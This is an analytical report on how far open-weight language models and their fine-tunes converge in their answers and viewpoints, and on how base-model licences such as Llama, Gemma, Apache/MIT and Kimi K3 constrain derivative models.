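In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. They looked only at wrong answers because two good models will agree on most questions simply by being right. Their data covered the answers of 349 models from a Hugging Face leaderboard to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. On average, a pair chose the same answer on 42% of the questions both got wrong, compared with 13% if the models had picked wrong answers at random.

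Sharing a base architecture raised a pair of models' estimated agreement by 7.6 percentage points, and coming from the same company raised it by 6.6. More accurate models also agreed more, even across different companies and architectures. On a second leaderboard, a Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, though they had no publicly stated connection.

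The 13% baseline has the same weakness as the one in *Artificial Hivemind*. Exam writers include wrong answers that look right, and people would presumably fall for many of the same ones. That objection doesn't apply to the comparison between related and unrelated pairs, because both were tested on the same wrong answers. A shared architecture increases agreement, but most of the agreement remains without one. Checking a Qwen derivative against a Llama derivative therefore provides some independence, but less than the different names suggest.

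Economists worry about such agreement when many organizations rely on the same system, a situation Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan called algorithmic monoculture in 2021. In their theory, an algorithm can help each firm that uses it but make hiring worse overall when all firms adopt it, because they all overlook the same strong candidates.

Kim and colleagues tested this by having 20 models rate 60 résumés for 30 jobs. In one simulation, every firm had the same job to fill and interviewed the quarter of applicants it rated highest. If 20 firms picked applicants independently and at random, 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. If every firm used the same model, 75% would get none. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none, though some of them may have been poor candidates for the job.

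The effects on hiring were more mixed. Firms were least likely to hire the best applicants when they all used one model. They did best with each AI company's newest model, even though those models agreed more than randomly chosen ones did. Applicants who found a job were more likely to get one they wanted when all firms used one model, because the same people received several offers and could choose.

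People whose position every chatbot leaves out are in much the same situation as applicants whom every firm rejects. But readers who keep seeing the same few arguments get no obvious benefit comparable to the extra job offers.

### Training data from the same assistants

Shared ancestry can't explain why models from different companies agree. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the companies may use some of the same data sources, or that their training data may include text written by other models, but they did not test either idea.

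Fine-tuners often add to this by having a popular assistant write their examples, as ai-sherpa did with Claude. There seems to be no reliable count of how many fine-tunes use machine-written data or which assistants wrote it. The assistant probably affects a fine-tune's stance on an issue most when the examples take a position on that issue, since examples on unrelated subjects passed on only a small part of a teacher model's preferences in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

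Shared data can reduce variety in a way that η² misses. Suppose that all twelve models in the first invented example train further on answers from one assistant whose stance is 0.5, and each moves halfway towards it. The averages for the three bases become 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, with fine-tunes 0.05 above and below:

SS_between = 4 × [(−0.1)² + 0² + 0.1²] = 0.08

SS_within = 12 × 0.05² = 0.03

η² = 0.08 / 0.11 ≈ 0.73

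Differences between base models account for the same share of the variation as before, but total variation has fallen by three quarters. The models would still appear on Hugging Face as three separate families.

Parikh describes a small case in which machine-written data may have spread a habit. In the census, 46% of answers to a request for any word were "serendipity". To trace the source, Parikh gave the same request to successive checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B. The pretrained base never gave that word in 199 valid answers. After supervised fine-tuning, the model gave it in 27 of 198, and later training made it less frequent.

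The word appears in only 395 of the model's 2.15 million fine-tuning examples. In the examples that teach tool use, an invented random-word tool returns it more often than any other word. This suggests a possible cause but does not establish it, and smaller models from the Allen Institute never gave the word at any stage.

Some sameness begins before post-training. Parikh took about six common answers in each category and checked which one the pretrained base models gave the highest probability. It was the most common answer overall in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Fine-tuning seems to have made models choose an answer that was already likely. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) used Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests on successive versions of Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, and also traced sameness back towards base models. If shared pretraining text is a large part of the cause,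 fine-tuners can't avoid this sameness just by using examples written by people.

Automated judges may also narrow the range of viewpoints. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of many answers and compared them with scores from reward models and language-model judges. The scores matched the human ratings less well where people disagreed or found several answers about equally good. A fine-tuner who keeps only the answers such a judge prefers could therefore discard others that many readers would like just as much.

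### Three meanings of a pluralistic model

People who disagree about whether this ecosystem is pluralistic often have different kinds of pluralism in mind. Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). An Overton-pluralistic model, named after the range of positions the public considers acceptable (the Overton window), presents the range of reasonable views in a single answer. A steerable model adopts a particular perspective when a user asks for it. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some population does.

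The optimistic case is strongest for steerable pluralism, since one base model can support many adapters that each take little compute to train. *Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) develops the idea further by connecting a large general model to smaller models, each trained on text from a different community. When a user asks for a certain perspective, the large model selects the comment from the most suitable community model and bases its answer on it. If a community has no model, someone can add one without retraining the rest.

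Users can also steer a single model through the prompt, without any training. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably made answers more diverse, and they criticize Jiang and colleagues for emphasizing changes to training. Parikh's results suggest that this added diversity is limited. In an earlier version of the census with 44 models, asking for "an unusual fruit" produced 12 different fruits, compared with 4 for the plain request, but 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan. A general request for an unusual political opinion may similarly bring up the best-known unusual opinion. Steering therefore works best for users who least need help discovering alternatives, because they can already ask for a less familiar position by name.

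Shared omissions are a more serious problem for Overton pluralism. In a survey of American students from around 2004, 14% named an orange first when asked for a fruit, compared with only 3 of 828 answers in Parikh's census. The models can certainly produce the word, but someone who asked several of them for a fruit would almost never get it. If they leave out political arguments in the same way, comparing chatbots will not reveal the gap. The fruit result may not carry over to political arguments, though, because a long answer can cover several positions, unlike a one-word answer.

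*Modular Pluralism* tries to fill such gaps by having the large model combine comments from all the community models into one answer. This should work when a community's training text contains the missing argument. It helps less when the community models share a base and their training text doesn't mention the argument either. The large model also summarizes the comments, so its tendencies can affect how much space each view gets.

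Distributional pluralism is the hardest of the three to achieve with a catalogue of models. On 14 of Parikh's categories, the most common answer made up 75% of responses when counting one answer per model, compared with 34% when people answered. Models can also miss differences that depend on who is answering. Two thirds of the American students named the United States when asked for a country, while the models named it twice in 820 answers and often chose Japan, France or Canada. The models' answers don't match this population's, even though spreading them across countries makes them look more diverse.

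*Modular Pluralism* weights the communities' answers by their share of the population. Hugging Face has no such mechanism, and downloads are heavily concentrated on a few models. If 40% of a country's people oppose a policy, 40 of the 100 available chatbots might oppose it too. But if those 40 chatbots handle 2% of conversations and each always gives its own position, users will see the opposing view in only 2% of answers. Anyone who looks for an opposing model can find one, so the catalogue offers steerable choice, but it falls far short of distributional pluralism, in which the answers people see would match the population's mix of views.

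## How use restrictions reach derivative models

Anyone who publishes a model with an unusual outlook needs permission from the company whose weights it contains. The Apache licence on Qwen3-8B gives fine-tuners almost complete freedom, but many other bases carry use restrictions that extend to derivatives. Meta attaches such restrictions to Llama, and Google attached them to its Gemma models until Gemma 4. OpenRAIL, an older family of restrictive licences, originated with BLOOM. BigScience (2022), the collaboration that built BLOOM, published its general-purpose OpenRAIL-M licence in August 2022. Hugging Face's *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License* (2022) followed in November and covers versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

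### What counts as a derivative

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (5 April 2025) lets people use, copy, change and distribute the model free of charge, and own the changes they make. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (25 September 2024) has the same structure. Both agreements cover "derivative works", which Meta does not define. In copyright law, the term means a new work based on an existing one, such as the translation of a novel. A fine-tune seems to fit that description, but a model that was trained only on Llama's answers and contains none of its weights probably does not.

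Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, last modified on 1 April 2026, apply to the models before Gemma 4 and have a much broader definition. A "model derivative" is any modification of Gemma, any work based on it, or any other model created by transferring patterns from Gemma's weights or outputs "in order to cause that model to perform similarly to Gemma". This expressly includes training on synthetic data. BigScience used almost the same definition in 2022.

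A Qwen model trained on Gemma's answers can be a Gemma derivative under Google's terms, but much depends on whether the developer was trying to make Qwen perform like Gemma. Someone who has Gemma write 50 examples of dream commentary is not obviously trying to do that.

### How the terms pass to the next user

Google passes on its use restrictions through a flow-down clause. Anyone who distributes Gemma or a derivative must include the restrictions in their own licence "as an enforceable provision", tell users about them and supply a copy of Google's terms. For example, the page for Mozilla's repackaged copy of Gemma 2 reproduces those terms. Offering the model through a website or an API also counts as distribution. BigScience's licence works in much the same way.

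A model with several ancestors can come with several sets of terms. On one model page, Nvidia lists its own open model licence, Apache 2.0, the Gemma terms and the Gemma use policy, plus separate terms for trying the model online.

Meta asks less of distributors, who must supply a copy of the agreement but need not write its restrictions into a licence of their own. Its agreement says that anyone who uses "any portion or element" of the Llama materials accepts the terms. This leaves a gap for people who use someone else's derivative, because Meta defines Llama 4 as what it distributes on its own download page, and its use policy covers "Llama Materials", whose definition does not mention other people's derivatives. Meta could argue that a fine-tune still contains a portion of Llama. Google closed the gap by naming derivatives in its use restrictions and by covering Gemma "regardless of the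 source that you obtained it from".

Both companies keep the list of forbidden uses in a separate policy and make it binding through a link. It is unclear what happens if they change the policy later, because neither agreement has a clause that lets the company amend it, and neither ties the user to a dated version of the policy. Since each company writes that the policy "is hereby incorporated", a fine-tuner can argue that only the version in force on the day of acceptance counts. But someone who downloads the same fine-tune two years later may be accepting a newer version. Google has revised its main terms, with versions dated April 2024, March 2025 and April 2026, so a careful fine-tuner would save dated copies of both the terms and the policy.

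### Which prohibitions touch viewpoints

Neither Meta nor Google forbids a model to take sides in politics. A fine-tuner could publish a socialist Llama or a libertarian Gemma and campaign with it. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* does limit how people may spread any opinion, by forbidding them to impersonate others without permission, present the model's output as human-written, or produce fake reviews or other false engagement.

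Other prohibitions concern content more directly. Meta bans the promotion of disinformation but does not define it, so a fine-tuner who disputes an official account of some event cannot be sure what the ban covers. OpenRAIL-M's ban is narrower, covering only verifiably false information spread in order to harm others. Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy*, dated 21 February 2024, forbids content that "promotes or encourages hatred". People sincerely disagree about whether that describes some religious teaching on homosexuality or some fierce criticism of a religion. Google decides first, because its terms let it restrict any use that it "reasonably believes" breaks them.

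Meta and Google prohibit the unlicensed practice of medicine, while OpenRAIL-M prohibits all medical advice. Ostrich 27B, the fine-tune trained on medicinal herbs and fasting, is based on Qwen. If it had been based on Gemma, Google's terms would probably have allowed it to write an essay in favour of fasting, but might not have allowed it to tell a diabetic user how to fast.

Google bans sexually explicit content, including sexual chatbots, except for educational, scientific, documentary and artistic purposes. Meta has no general ban on explicit fiction for adults, which matters to the many hobbyists who make role-play models. Meta does prohibit military uses and weapons development, but people may still use a model to argue for or against gun control.

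Google also prohibits attempts to "override or circumvent safety filters". Abliteration is hard to reconcile with this rule, even if the person doing it only wants frank answers about history.

The requirement to obey applicable law may restrict viewpoints more than any item on these lists. Thai law, for example, makes it a crime to insult the king. A Thai group whose Llama derivative criticized the monarchy could be prosecuted at home and also lose its licence from an American company. The same clause hardly affects a group in a country that strongly protects political speech, so the same licence permits different opinions in different countries.

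### User limits and excluded regions

Meta's licences also require a company to get Meta's permission if its products had more than 700 million monthly users in the calendar month before the model's release. For Llama 4 that month was March 2025, so a company that passed the limit later is not affected. When Meta introduced the rule with Llama 2, Fortune (2023) described it as a way to lock out rivals. A company covered by the rule can't easily avoid it by starting from a hobbyist's derivative, because Meta waives it only for people who receive the model inside a finished product.

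Meta's use policy for Llama 4 withholds the rights to the multimodal models from people who live in the European Union and companies based there, although they may use finished products that contain the models. The Llama 4 models accept images as well as text, so the exclusion covers the main models in the family. A fine-tuner who reads only the licence would miss the exclusion because it appears in the use policy.

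### One fine-tune from download to dataset

A civic group in Dublin that wants a chatbot to explain both sides of a referendum can't use Llama 4, so it might choose the text-only Llama 3.2 3B. The group would accept the licence by clicking a button or by using the model. Its contract would then be with Meta's Irish company and governed by Californian law.

The group trains an adapter on leaflets from past campaigns. This needs no further permission, and as far as Meta is concerned, the group owns its adapter. While the model stays on the group's own computers, its main duties are to obey the law and the use policy.

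Next, the group merges its model with another that writes in plainer language. Both models have to come from the same base, so Meta's Apache-licensed Muse Glimmer would not work. The group finds another hobbyist's fine-tune of Llama 3.2 3B with an Apache 2.0 label. If the download contains the full weights, the label is misleading, because the hobbyist cannot give away rights that belong to Meta. If it contains only an adapter, the hobbyist may well be entitled to choose Apache, though it is an open question whether an adapter is a derivative work of Llama.

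The answer makes little difference to the merged model, which includes Llama's weights either way. The group should follow both licences, which it can do because Apache mainly requires it to keep notices and mark changes. Meta might still have to argue that the merged model includes Llama's weights, since averaging can change nearly every number in the file. Mistral's terms for its coding model Devstral 2 are clearer. According to Willison, in *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”*, Mistral applies that model's revenue limit to "any derivatives, modifications, or combined works based on it", whoever provides them.

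To publish the merged model, the group must do four things:

- include a copy of Meta's agreement
- display "Built with Llama" on a related page
- add a text file with a copyright notice that Meta prescribes
- give the model a name that begins with "Llama"

A fine-tuner can offer its own changes under Apache, but it should not label the whole model Apache. With an older Gemma model, it would also have to write Google's restrictions into its own licence. The advice on names would be nearly the opposite, since Google's *Gemma model variant naming & attribution guidelines* ask fine-tuners to keep "gemma" out of the model's name and mention it later in the repository path.

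Finally, the group has its model write 10,000 questions and answers about referendums, and uses them to train Qwen3-8B. The Llama 2 licence prohibited using outputs to improve other language models. The newer licences allow this, but if the group publishes the Qwen model, that model's name must also begin with "Llama". The other duties apply to products that contain Llama, which the Qwen model arguably doesn't. It is also uncertain whether text from the group's merged model counts as output of Meta's materials, so the safe course is to use the name.

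All of Gemma's use restrictions would carry over to the Qwen model if the group wanted it to perform similarly to Gemma, even though it contains no Gemma weights. If the group only wanted to teach it about referendums, there is a good argument that the restrictions would not apply.

It is even less clear how the Gemma terms apply to a stranger who downloads the 10,000 examples. Google states that outputs are not derivatives, so the terms do not cover the dataset itself. They might still cover a model that the stranger trains on it, even if the stranger has never heard of Gemma.

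The group would face other rules if it used a model through a company's servers. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* prohibit using that service to develop competing models. Such terms can apply even to an openly licensed model. According to a reply in *GEMMA API. Important question*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Gemma 4 is subject to the company's API terms and a prohibited-use policy when people use it through Google AI Studio, but not when they download the weights.

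### What the group risks

If the group breaks the agreement, Meta may end it, and the group must then delete the Llama materials and stop using them. Meta does not mention derivatives in this clause, but the group could hardly run its merged model without using Llama. Google requires the group to delete derivatives as well, but only copies in the group's "possession or control". This does not cover copies that other people have already downloaded, and neither company explains whether those people keep their rights.

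Another of Meta's terms could hurt a small organisation more than the use policy. The group must indemnify Meta against any third-party claim over the group's use or distribution of the model. If a politician sued both of them over a false statement by the chatbot, the group might have to pay Meta's costs as well as its own.

The other term ends the licence of anyone who sues Meta, or any other entity, claiming that Llama or its outputs infringe their intellectual property. A local newspaper that fine-tuned Llama on its archive would lose the right to use its own model if it sued over articles in Llama's training data. Publishers with distinctive archives are among the organisations best placed to add viewpoints to the ecosystem, but under this clause they must choose between using Llama and defending their copyright.

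### Muse Spark Open

Meta's newest restrictive licence, the Muse Model License, came with Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model released on 15 October 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the licence as having "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free.

Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, finds nearly every kind of restriction from recent years in the Muse Spark Open licence. Products must display "Built with Muse", users must accept a use policy, and some companies need a separate agreement with Meta. Lambert reads these terms as also applying to outputs and derivatives, which makes it uncertain whether fine-tuners can safely use the model to write training data. The licence allows internal research and internal applications. According to Riley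 (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, the licence prohibits military and critical-infrastructure uses.

The two accounts differ on who needs the separate agreement. Lambert puts the threshold at $20 million a month, or $240 million a year, across a company's entire business. Riley puts it at $20 million over 12 months, and only for companies that sell the model as a hosted service. A hosting start-up with $50 million in annual revenue would therefore need an agreement under Riley's account but not Lambert's. A large bank that built the model into its app would need one only under Lambert's. Riley's version is probably more accurate because it is more specific and closely resembles a clause in the licence for Moonshot's Kimi K3.

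The Dublin group would be below both thresholds. It would still have to display the label, follow the use policy and worry about its dataset. It probably could not run a model of this size itself, so it would depend on a hosting company, which might need its own agreement with Meta.

By contrast, Meta had released Muse Glimmer that August under an Apache licence. Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* points out that this licence has no user threshold, no use policy and none of Llama's redistribution conditions. Meta thus gives fine-tuners much more freedom with this 30-billion-parameter model than with its strongest open-weight model.

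### Whether a company could enforce its terms

A company's power over derivatives depends heavily on whether copyright protects model weights. American copyright protects original human expression. In training, a program sets billions of weights, and no person chooses any of them. A company can argue that its staff made creative choices about data and methods, but those choices shaped the training process and are hard to find in the resulting weights. The US Supreme Court also held in 1991, in a case about a telephone directory, that effort and expense alone do not qualify a work for copyright.

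The European Union also has a special right for databases that took substantial investment. It covers collections whose items people can look up individually, and a model's weights don't fit that description well.

Contract law gives the companies a better argument against people who accepted the terms. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an American appeals court enforced the licence on a CD-ROM of telephone listings while assuming that copyright did not protect the listings themselves. Copyright may not protect model weights either. Some other American courts have been less willing to let contracts provide protection that copyright does not, so the argument might not succeed everywhere. Courts usually enforce terms that a user clicked to accept, but are more sceptical of terms that were only available through a link.

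A contract generally binds only the people who made it. The judges in *ProCD* remarked that the licence would not affect someone who found the disc on the street. A person who downloads a compressed copy of the Dublin group's model from a third account, with an Apache label and no mention of Meta, is in much the same position. If copyright protects the weights, Meta can still act against that person, because copying without a valid licence is infringement. If it doesn't, Meta can mostly act only against people who agreed to its terms.

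Flow-down clauses are meant to solve this by creating a contract at every step. But the contract at the second step is between the group and its users, so the group may be the only party that can enforce it. A small civic group is unlikely to sue a stranger over Google's use policy. Google might claim rights as an intended beneficiary of that contract, though its terms do not settle whether it has them. A company that gives a model away would also struggle to show how much money it lost if it sought damages.

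Meta has asserted copyright in model weights outside court. In March 2023, after the first LLaMA model leaked, the company sent GitHub a takedown notice against a project that helped people download it. A takedown notice is only a claim, and websites often comply without a judge examining the claim. Lambert calls the Muse licence "unproven in court" and expects Meta to pursue only egregious violations.

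In practice, the companies have the most power over models that run on a hosting provider's servers. Google reserves the right to restrict forbidden uses "remotely or otherwise", but it has no obvious way to disable a model downloaded to a laptop. A hosting provider has money and a business relationship to protect, so it may drop a model after one letter from a lawyer. A derivative with a controversial outlook could therefore remain easy to download but become hard to find in the hosted form that most people can use.

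### The dispute over use restrictions

Supporters see use restrictions as a way to publish powerful models without giving up all responsibility for them. Google's *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024) presents the company's terms as a way to widen access while developers agree to avoid harmful uses. It calls Gemma an "open model" rather than open source because it accepts that the two are different. A licence can restrict conduct that local law does not yet cover, and it gives a company or hosting site a stated reason to act against serious abuse. Honest organisations can also learn from it what the model's developer considers dangerous.

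Advocates of open source object that any use policy, however sensible, takes away the freedom to use a model for any purpose. They also make the practical objection that fraudsters and propagandists will ignore the terms while careful organisations pay lawyers to read them. The evidence on enforcement supports this, since a company can easily identify a charity that puts "Built with Llama" on its website but can rarely identify someone who misuses a downloaded model in private.

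Restrictions may also drive users away from the developer's models. Willison wrote in April 2025 that Llama's licence was becoming a liability for Meta now that it had strong competitors, because the licence was just restrictive enough to decide which model people chose. Futurum Group argues that equipment makers and software vendors will not build products on a model whose licence has conditions. Lambert thinks licences have not determined adoption so far but could in future.

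The outright bans in these policies, such as the ban on promoting terrorism, are a fairly small concern for pluralism because few people want models that express the banned opinions. Vague terms such as "hatred" and "disinformation" are a larger concern. A cautious group that can't tell what these terms cover will also avoid content that may be allowed, and the company that wrote the policy decides who has violated it. The Dublin group could avoid this problem by starting from an Apache-licensed model. It would still have to obey defamation and election laws, but the courts would decide whether it had broken them.

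## The move to Apache and MIT licences and the new revenue limits

Several of the largest developers now release models under Apache 2.0 or MIT, two software licences that are decades old and contain no use policy. In 2026, some developers began to use more restrictive licences for their biggest models, mainly to collect money from companies that host those models.

### What Apache and MIT allow

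The MIT licence lets anyone use, copy, modify, merge, publish, sublicense and sell the software, provided that every copy includes the copyright notice and the licence text. Apache 2.0 is longer but gives much the same freedom. Someone who fine-tunes Qwen3-8B can sell the result, keep it private, or publish it and choose their own licence for the changes.

The Apache licence involves a little more paperwork. Anyone who passes on a model must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they have changed. Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing* points out that a fine-tuner therefore can't present the model as built from scratch. In practice, a line in the model card is usually enough.

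Apache also includes a patent grant. A company that publishes a model may still hold patents on parts of its design, so Apache requires everyone who contributed to the release to license any of their patents that using their contribution would otherwise infringe. The grant doesn't cover patents on methods that the fine-tuner adds, and it ends for anyone who sues claiming that the model infringes a patent. Copyright lawsuits don't affect it, so a newspaper that fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on its archive could sue Alibaba over articles in the training data and keep using its model, which Meta's Llama licence would not allow. MIT does not mention patents, though a court might find that permission to use and sell the software implies a patent licence.

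Under its terms, the Apache copyright licence is perpetual and irrevocable. A developer can delete a model from its website or choose stricter terms for the next version, but it can't cancel the rights of people who already have a copy. They can also pass the model on to others. The MIT licence doesn't include the word "irrevocable", and lawyers disagree about whether a developer could revoke a licence it gave away for free. A developer that tried would face objections from those who had relied on it, and would have no practical way to recall the files.

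Neither licence was written for language models. The Linux Foundation's *Why We Built the OpenMDW License* (2025) presents a permissive alternative for models and data, which the foundation developed with Amazon, Meta, IBM, Microsoft and others. NVIDIA also wrote its own model agreement, which follows Apache's wording but expressly includes checkpoints and learnt weights. Using Apache or MIT for models probably does fine-tuners little harm. If copyright protects weights, the developer clearly meant to license them, and if it doesn't, nobody needs a copyright licence.

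Like Qwen3-8B, Mistral Large 3 has an Apache licence but undisclosed training data. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* lists no information about the data for either pretraining or fine-tuning. Releasing one model under a permissive licence also does not commit a developer to doing the same for later models. Mistral released Large 3 under Apache in December 2025 and, ten months later, released Large 4 under Mistral's own, more restrictive licence.

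### Major releases and their licences

| Date | Model | Parameters of the largest version | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | 70 billion | Meta's own |
| September 2023 | Mistral 7B | 7 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| July 2024 | Mistral Large 2 | 123 billion | Mistral's research licence |
| September 2024 | Qwen2.5, most sizes | 32 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| September 2024 | Qwen2.5, 3B and 72B | 72 billion | Alibaba's own |
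| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | MIT |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | 400 billion | Meta's own |
| April 2025 | Qwen3 | 235 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | Modified MIT |
| July 2025 | GLM-4.5 | 355 billion | MIT |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss | 120 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| December 2025 | Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| December 2025 | Devstral 2 | 123 billion | Modified MIT with a revenue limit |
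| From December 2025 | Nemotron 3 | 561 billion | Nvidia's own |
| April 2026 | Gemma 4 | 31 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Moonshot's own |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | Meta's own |
| October 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | Mistral's own |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | Moonshot's own |
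| December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | Amazon's own |

The shift towards permissive licences was clearest between early 2025 and spring 2026. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 under a licence with a list of forbidden uses much like OpenRAIL's. A month later it released R1 under the MIT licence and expressly allowed people to train other models on R1's answers. Google dropped its use restrictions with Gemma 4.

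Mistral has never settled on one approach. It released its first model under Apache, put Large 2 under a Mistral research licence, returned to Apache for Large 3, and that same month attached a revenue limit to Devstral 2. According to the licence text Willison quotes, nobody may use Devstral 2 if their company or their employer had revenue above $20 million in the preceding month. Read literally, this stops an engineer at a large company from fine-tuning the model even as a personal project.

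### Why developers chose permissive terms

Developers were competing for users who could easily switch, so a developer with stricter terms than those of comparable models had to give people some other reason to choose its model. In July 2025, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai (the Chinese company behind GLM) all released strong models. Willison noted that Moonshot's Kimi K2 was the only one of them with a non-standard licence.

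Chinese companies also needed to become known abroad. According to the technology blog Interconnected, Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company decided to publish the weights of later ones. Hardly anyone in the United States had heard of Moonshot before programmers there found that the open models were good and cheap.

Publishing weights can also make up for a shortage of chips. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the weights lets other companies serve customers whom Moonshot can't, including those who would never send confidential data to a Chinese company's servers.

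American developers now compete for the same users. Reflection AI released the weights of its 501-billion-parameter model Beam in October 2026, a day after Meta released Muse Spark Open. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) describes Beam as a challenge to the Chinese models that many American companies have adopted to save money. Amazon (2026) says it published Ergo's weights because customers wanted control.

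People often mention corporate lawyers as another pressure. Many legal departments approved Apache and MIT years ago, but they have to read a custom licence line by line, and again whenever the developer changes it. MiniMax, another Chinese company, required permission for commercial use of its M2.7 model. The licence defined commercial use so broadly that, taken literally, a programmer needed permission to use a private copy to write code for a commercial app. The definition also named fine-tunes. According to BestHub, a MiniMax employee then assured users that such coding was free, and the company revised the licence. A cautious lawyer would probably not have approved the original licence based on an employee's assurance. There seems to be no systematic evidence, though, on how often companies reject a model because of its licence.

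### Whether licences decide adoption

Lambert's view that licences have not determined adoption so far fits the record of fine-tuning. Mistral had an excellent small model under Apache, but fine-tuners moved to Llama, whose licence was much more restrictive. Qwen then overtook Llama with mostly permissive terms, but DeepSeek's MIT licence did not bring it a similar following. In February 2026, all the Chinese developers other than Alibaba together had only about 1% of new derivatives. Many of Alibaba's models fit on one graphics card, while DeepSeek's main models need a server full of them.

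In August 2024, the German company Black Forest Labs released the image generator FLUX.1-dev under a non-commercial licence and a faster version, FLUX.1-schnell, under Apache. In Laufer and colleagues' data, FLUX.1-dev had more models derived directly from it than any other model. Hobbyists plainly didn't avoid it because of its terms, but the comparison doesn't rule out that the licence had some effect, because FLUX.1-dev also makes better images than FLUX.1-schnell and is easier to fine-tune.

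Developers' own complaints also suggest this. Mozilla and the research firm SlashData asked 1,411 developers about their difficulties with open models. The most common answers were computing costs (27%), security, privacy or compliance (26%) and maintenance (24%). Developers who had given up on open models mentioned compliance about as often as those who still used them, but they more often had trouble running the models. The survey may understate the role of licences, because licensing was not a separate category and "compliance" could include it, and a developer whose lawyers had ruled out a model might never have tried it.

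The licence probably matters most to companies that sell products, as Futurum Group expects. The popular Gemma series offers a way to test this, because Google changed the licence between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. If licences matter mainly to companies, their use of Gemma should have grown more than hobbyists' use between the two generations. A simple count of derivatives would not be enough, because Gemma 4 is also a better model.

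### From Kimi K2 to Kimi K3

Moonshot's K2 licence reproduces the whole MIT text and adds one sentence, as the copy in ScanCode LicenseDB's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025* shows. A product that uses K2 or a derivative must prominently display "Kimi K2" if it has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. The sentence requires no payment or permission, and it will affect hardly any community projects. Moonshot used the same sentence for K2.5 in January 2026.

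With K3, whose weights came out on 27 July 2026, Moonshot kept the label requirement and added a much more important rule. The Kimi K3 License requires a separate agreement with Moonshot if two conditions hold:

- the company or an affiliate runs a "Model as a Service" business
- the whole group's revenue exceeds $20 million over any consecutive 12 months

Without that agreement, the company may not use K3 or its derivatives "for any commercial purpose". The revenue need not have anything to do with Kimi. A retailer with billions in sales that also runs a small model-hosting business would need Moonshot's permission even to put K3 into an unrelated shopping app, while a bank of the same size that does not sell access to models would not need permission.

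Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds it. Even so, seven providers were already offering K3 through OpenRouter on the day of its release, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The matching prices would make sense if Moonshot takes a share of the revenue, but that is a guess.

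The rule also creates a political risk. A company that downloads weights and runs them has no dealings with the developer. Interconnected cites an argument by Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, that American courts might treat such a download as information, which the government has less power to restrict. A contract with Moonshot, however, is clearly a business transaction. If the US government put Moonshot on a sanctions list, American hosts would have to stop selling access to K3. Washington debated a ban on Chinese open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against one, according to Mozilla.

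### What the K3 rule means for training platforms

Moonshot defines "Model as a Service" as giving others access to inference (running the model) or fine-tuning in a way that gives them meaningful control over "the inputs, parameters, or training data". A website where customers upload a dataset and get back an adapted K3 fits this definition. If such a platform earns $30 million a year, it needs an agreement with Moonshot before it can offer K3, even if only $1 million of that comes from fine-tuning. A competitor with $5 million in revenue does not need one.

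The customers themselves are free to train K3, publish the result and sell it. But K3 is so large that they need a platform more than most fine-tuners do. The weights take up 1.56 terabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory:

1,560 / 80 = 19.5

Just holding the model in memory therefore takes 20 H100s, or about $40 an hour at $2 per chip. A skilled team could rent that many chips and do the training itself. A company that rents out bare chips probably isn't offering a model as a service, since the team installs K3 and controls how it runs. But most volunteers would find it far easier to use a platform that has already solved the technical problems, and Moonshot can now decide which of the larger platforms may offer K3.

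The same rule applies when a platform hosts the finished model. K3's licence covers derivatives as well as the original, so if a group trains K3 to argue from a Buddhist point of view, a host above the threshold needs Moonshot's agreement to offer that version. Nothing suggests that Moonshot has used these agreements to control what derivatives say, but needing one gives hosts another reason to be wary of controversial models.

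Hosts can also add their own terms, as Google does for its API. Databricks, an American data company, forbids customers of its hosted Kimi models from using the models, their derivatives or their outputs to build competing AI systems. The K3 licence does not impose this ban on people who download the weights.

The rule does not apply to internal use, which Moonshot defines as any use that keeps the model and its outputs from third parties, or to people who use K3 through Moonshot's own products or its "certified inference partners". A university could fine-tune K3 for its own staff without an agreement, however large its budget. If it sold fine-tuning to outside researchers, it would probably need an agreement, because the licence has no exemption for non-profits. If it offered the service for free, it could argue that it had no business and no commercial purpose.

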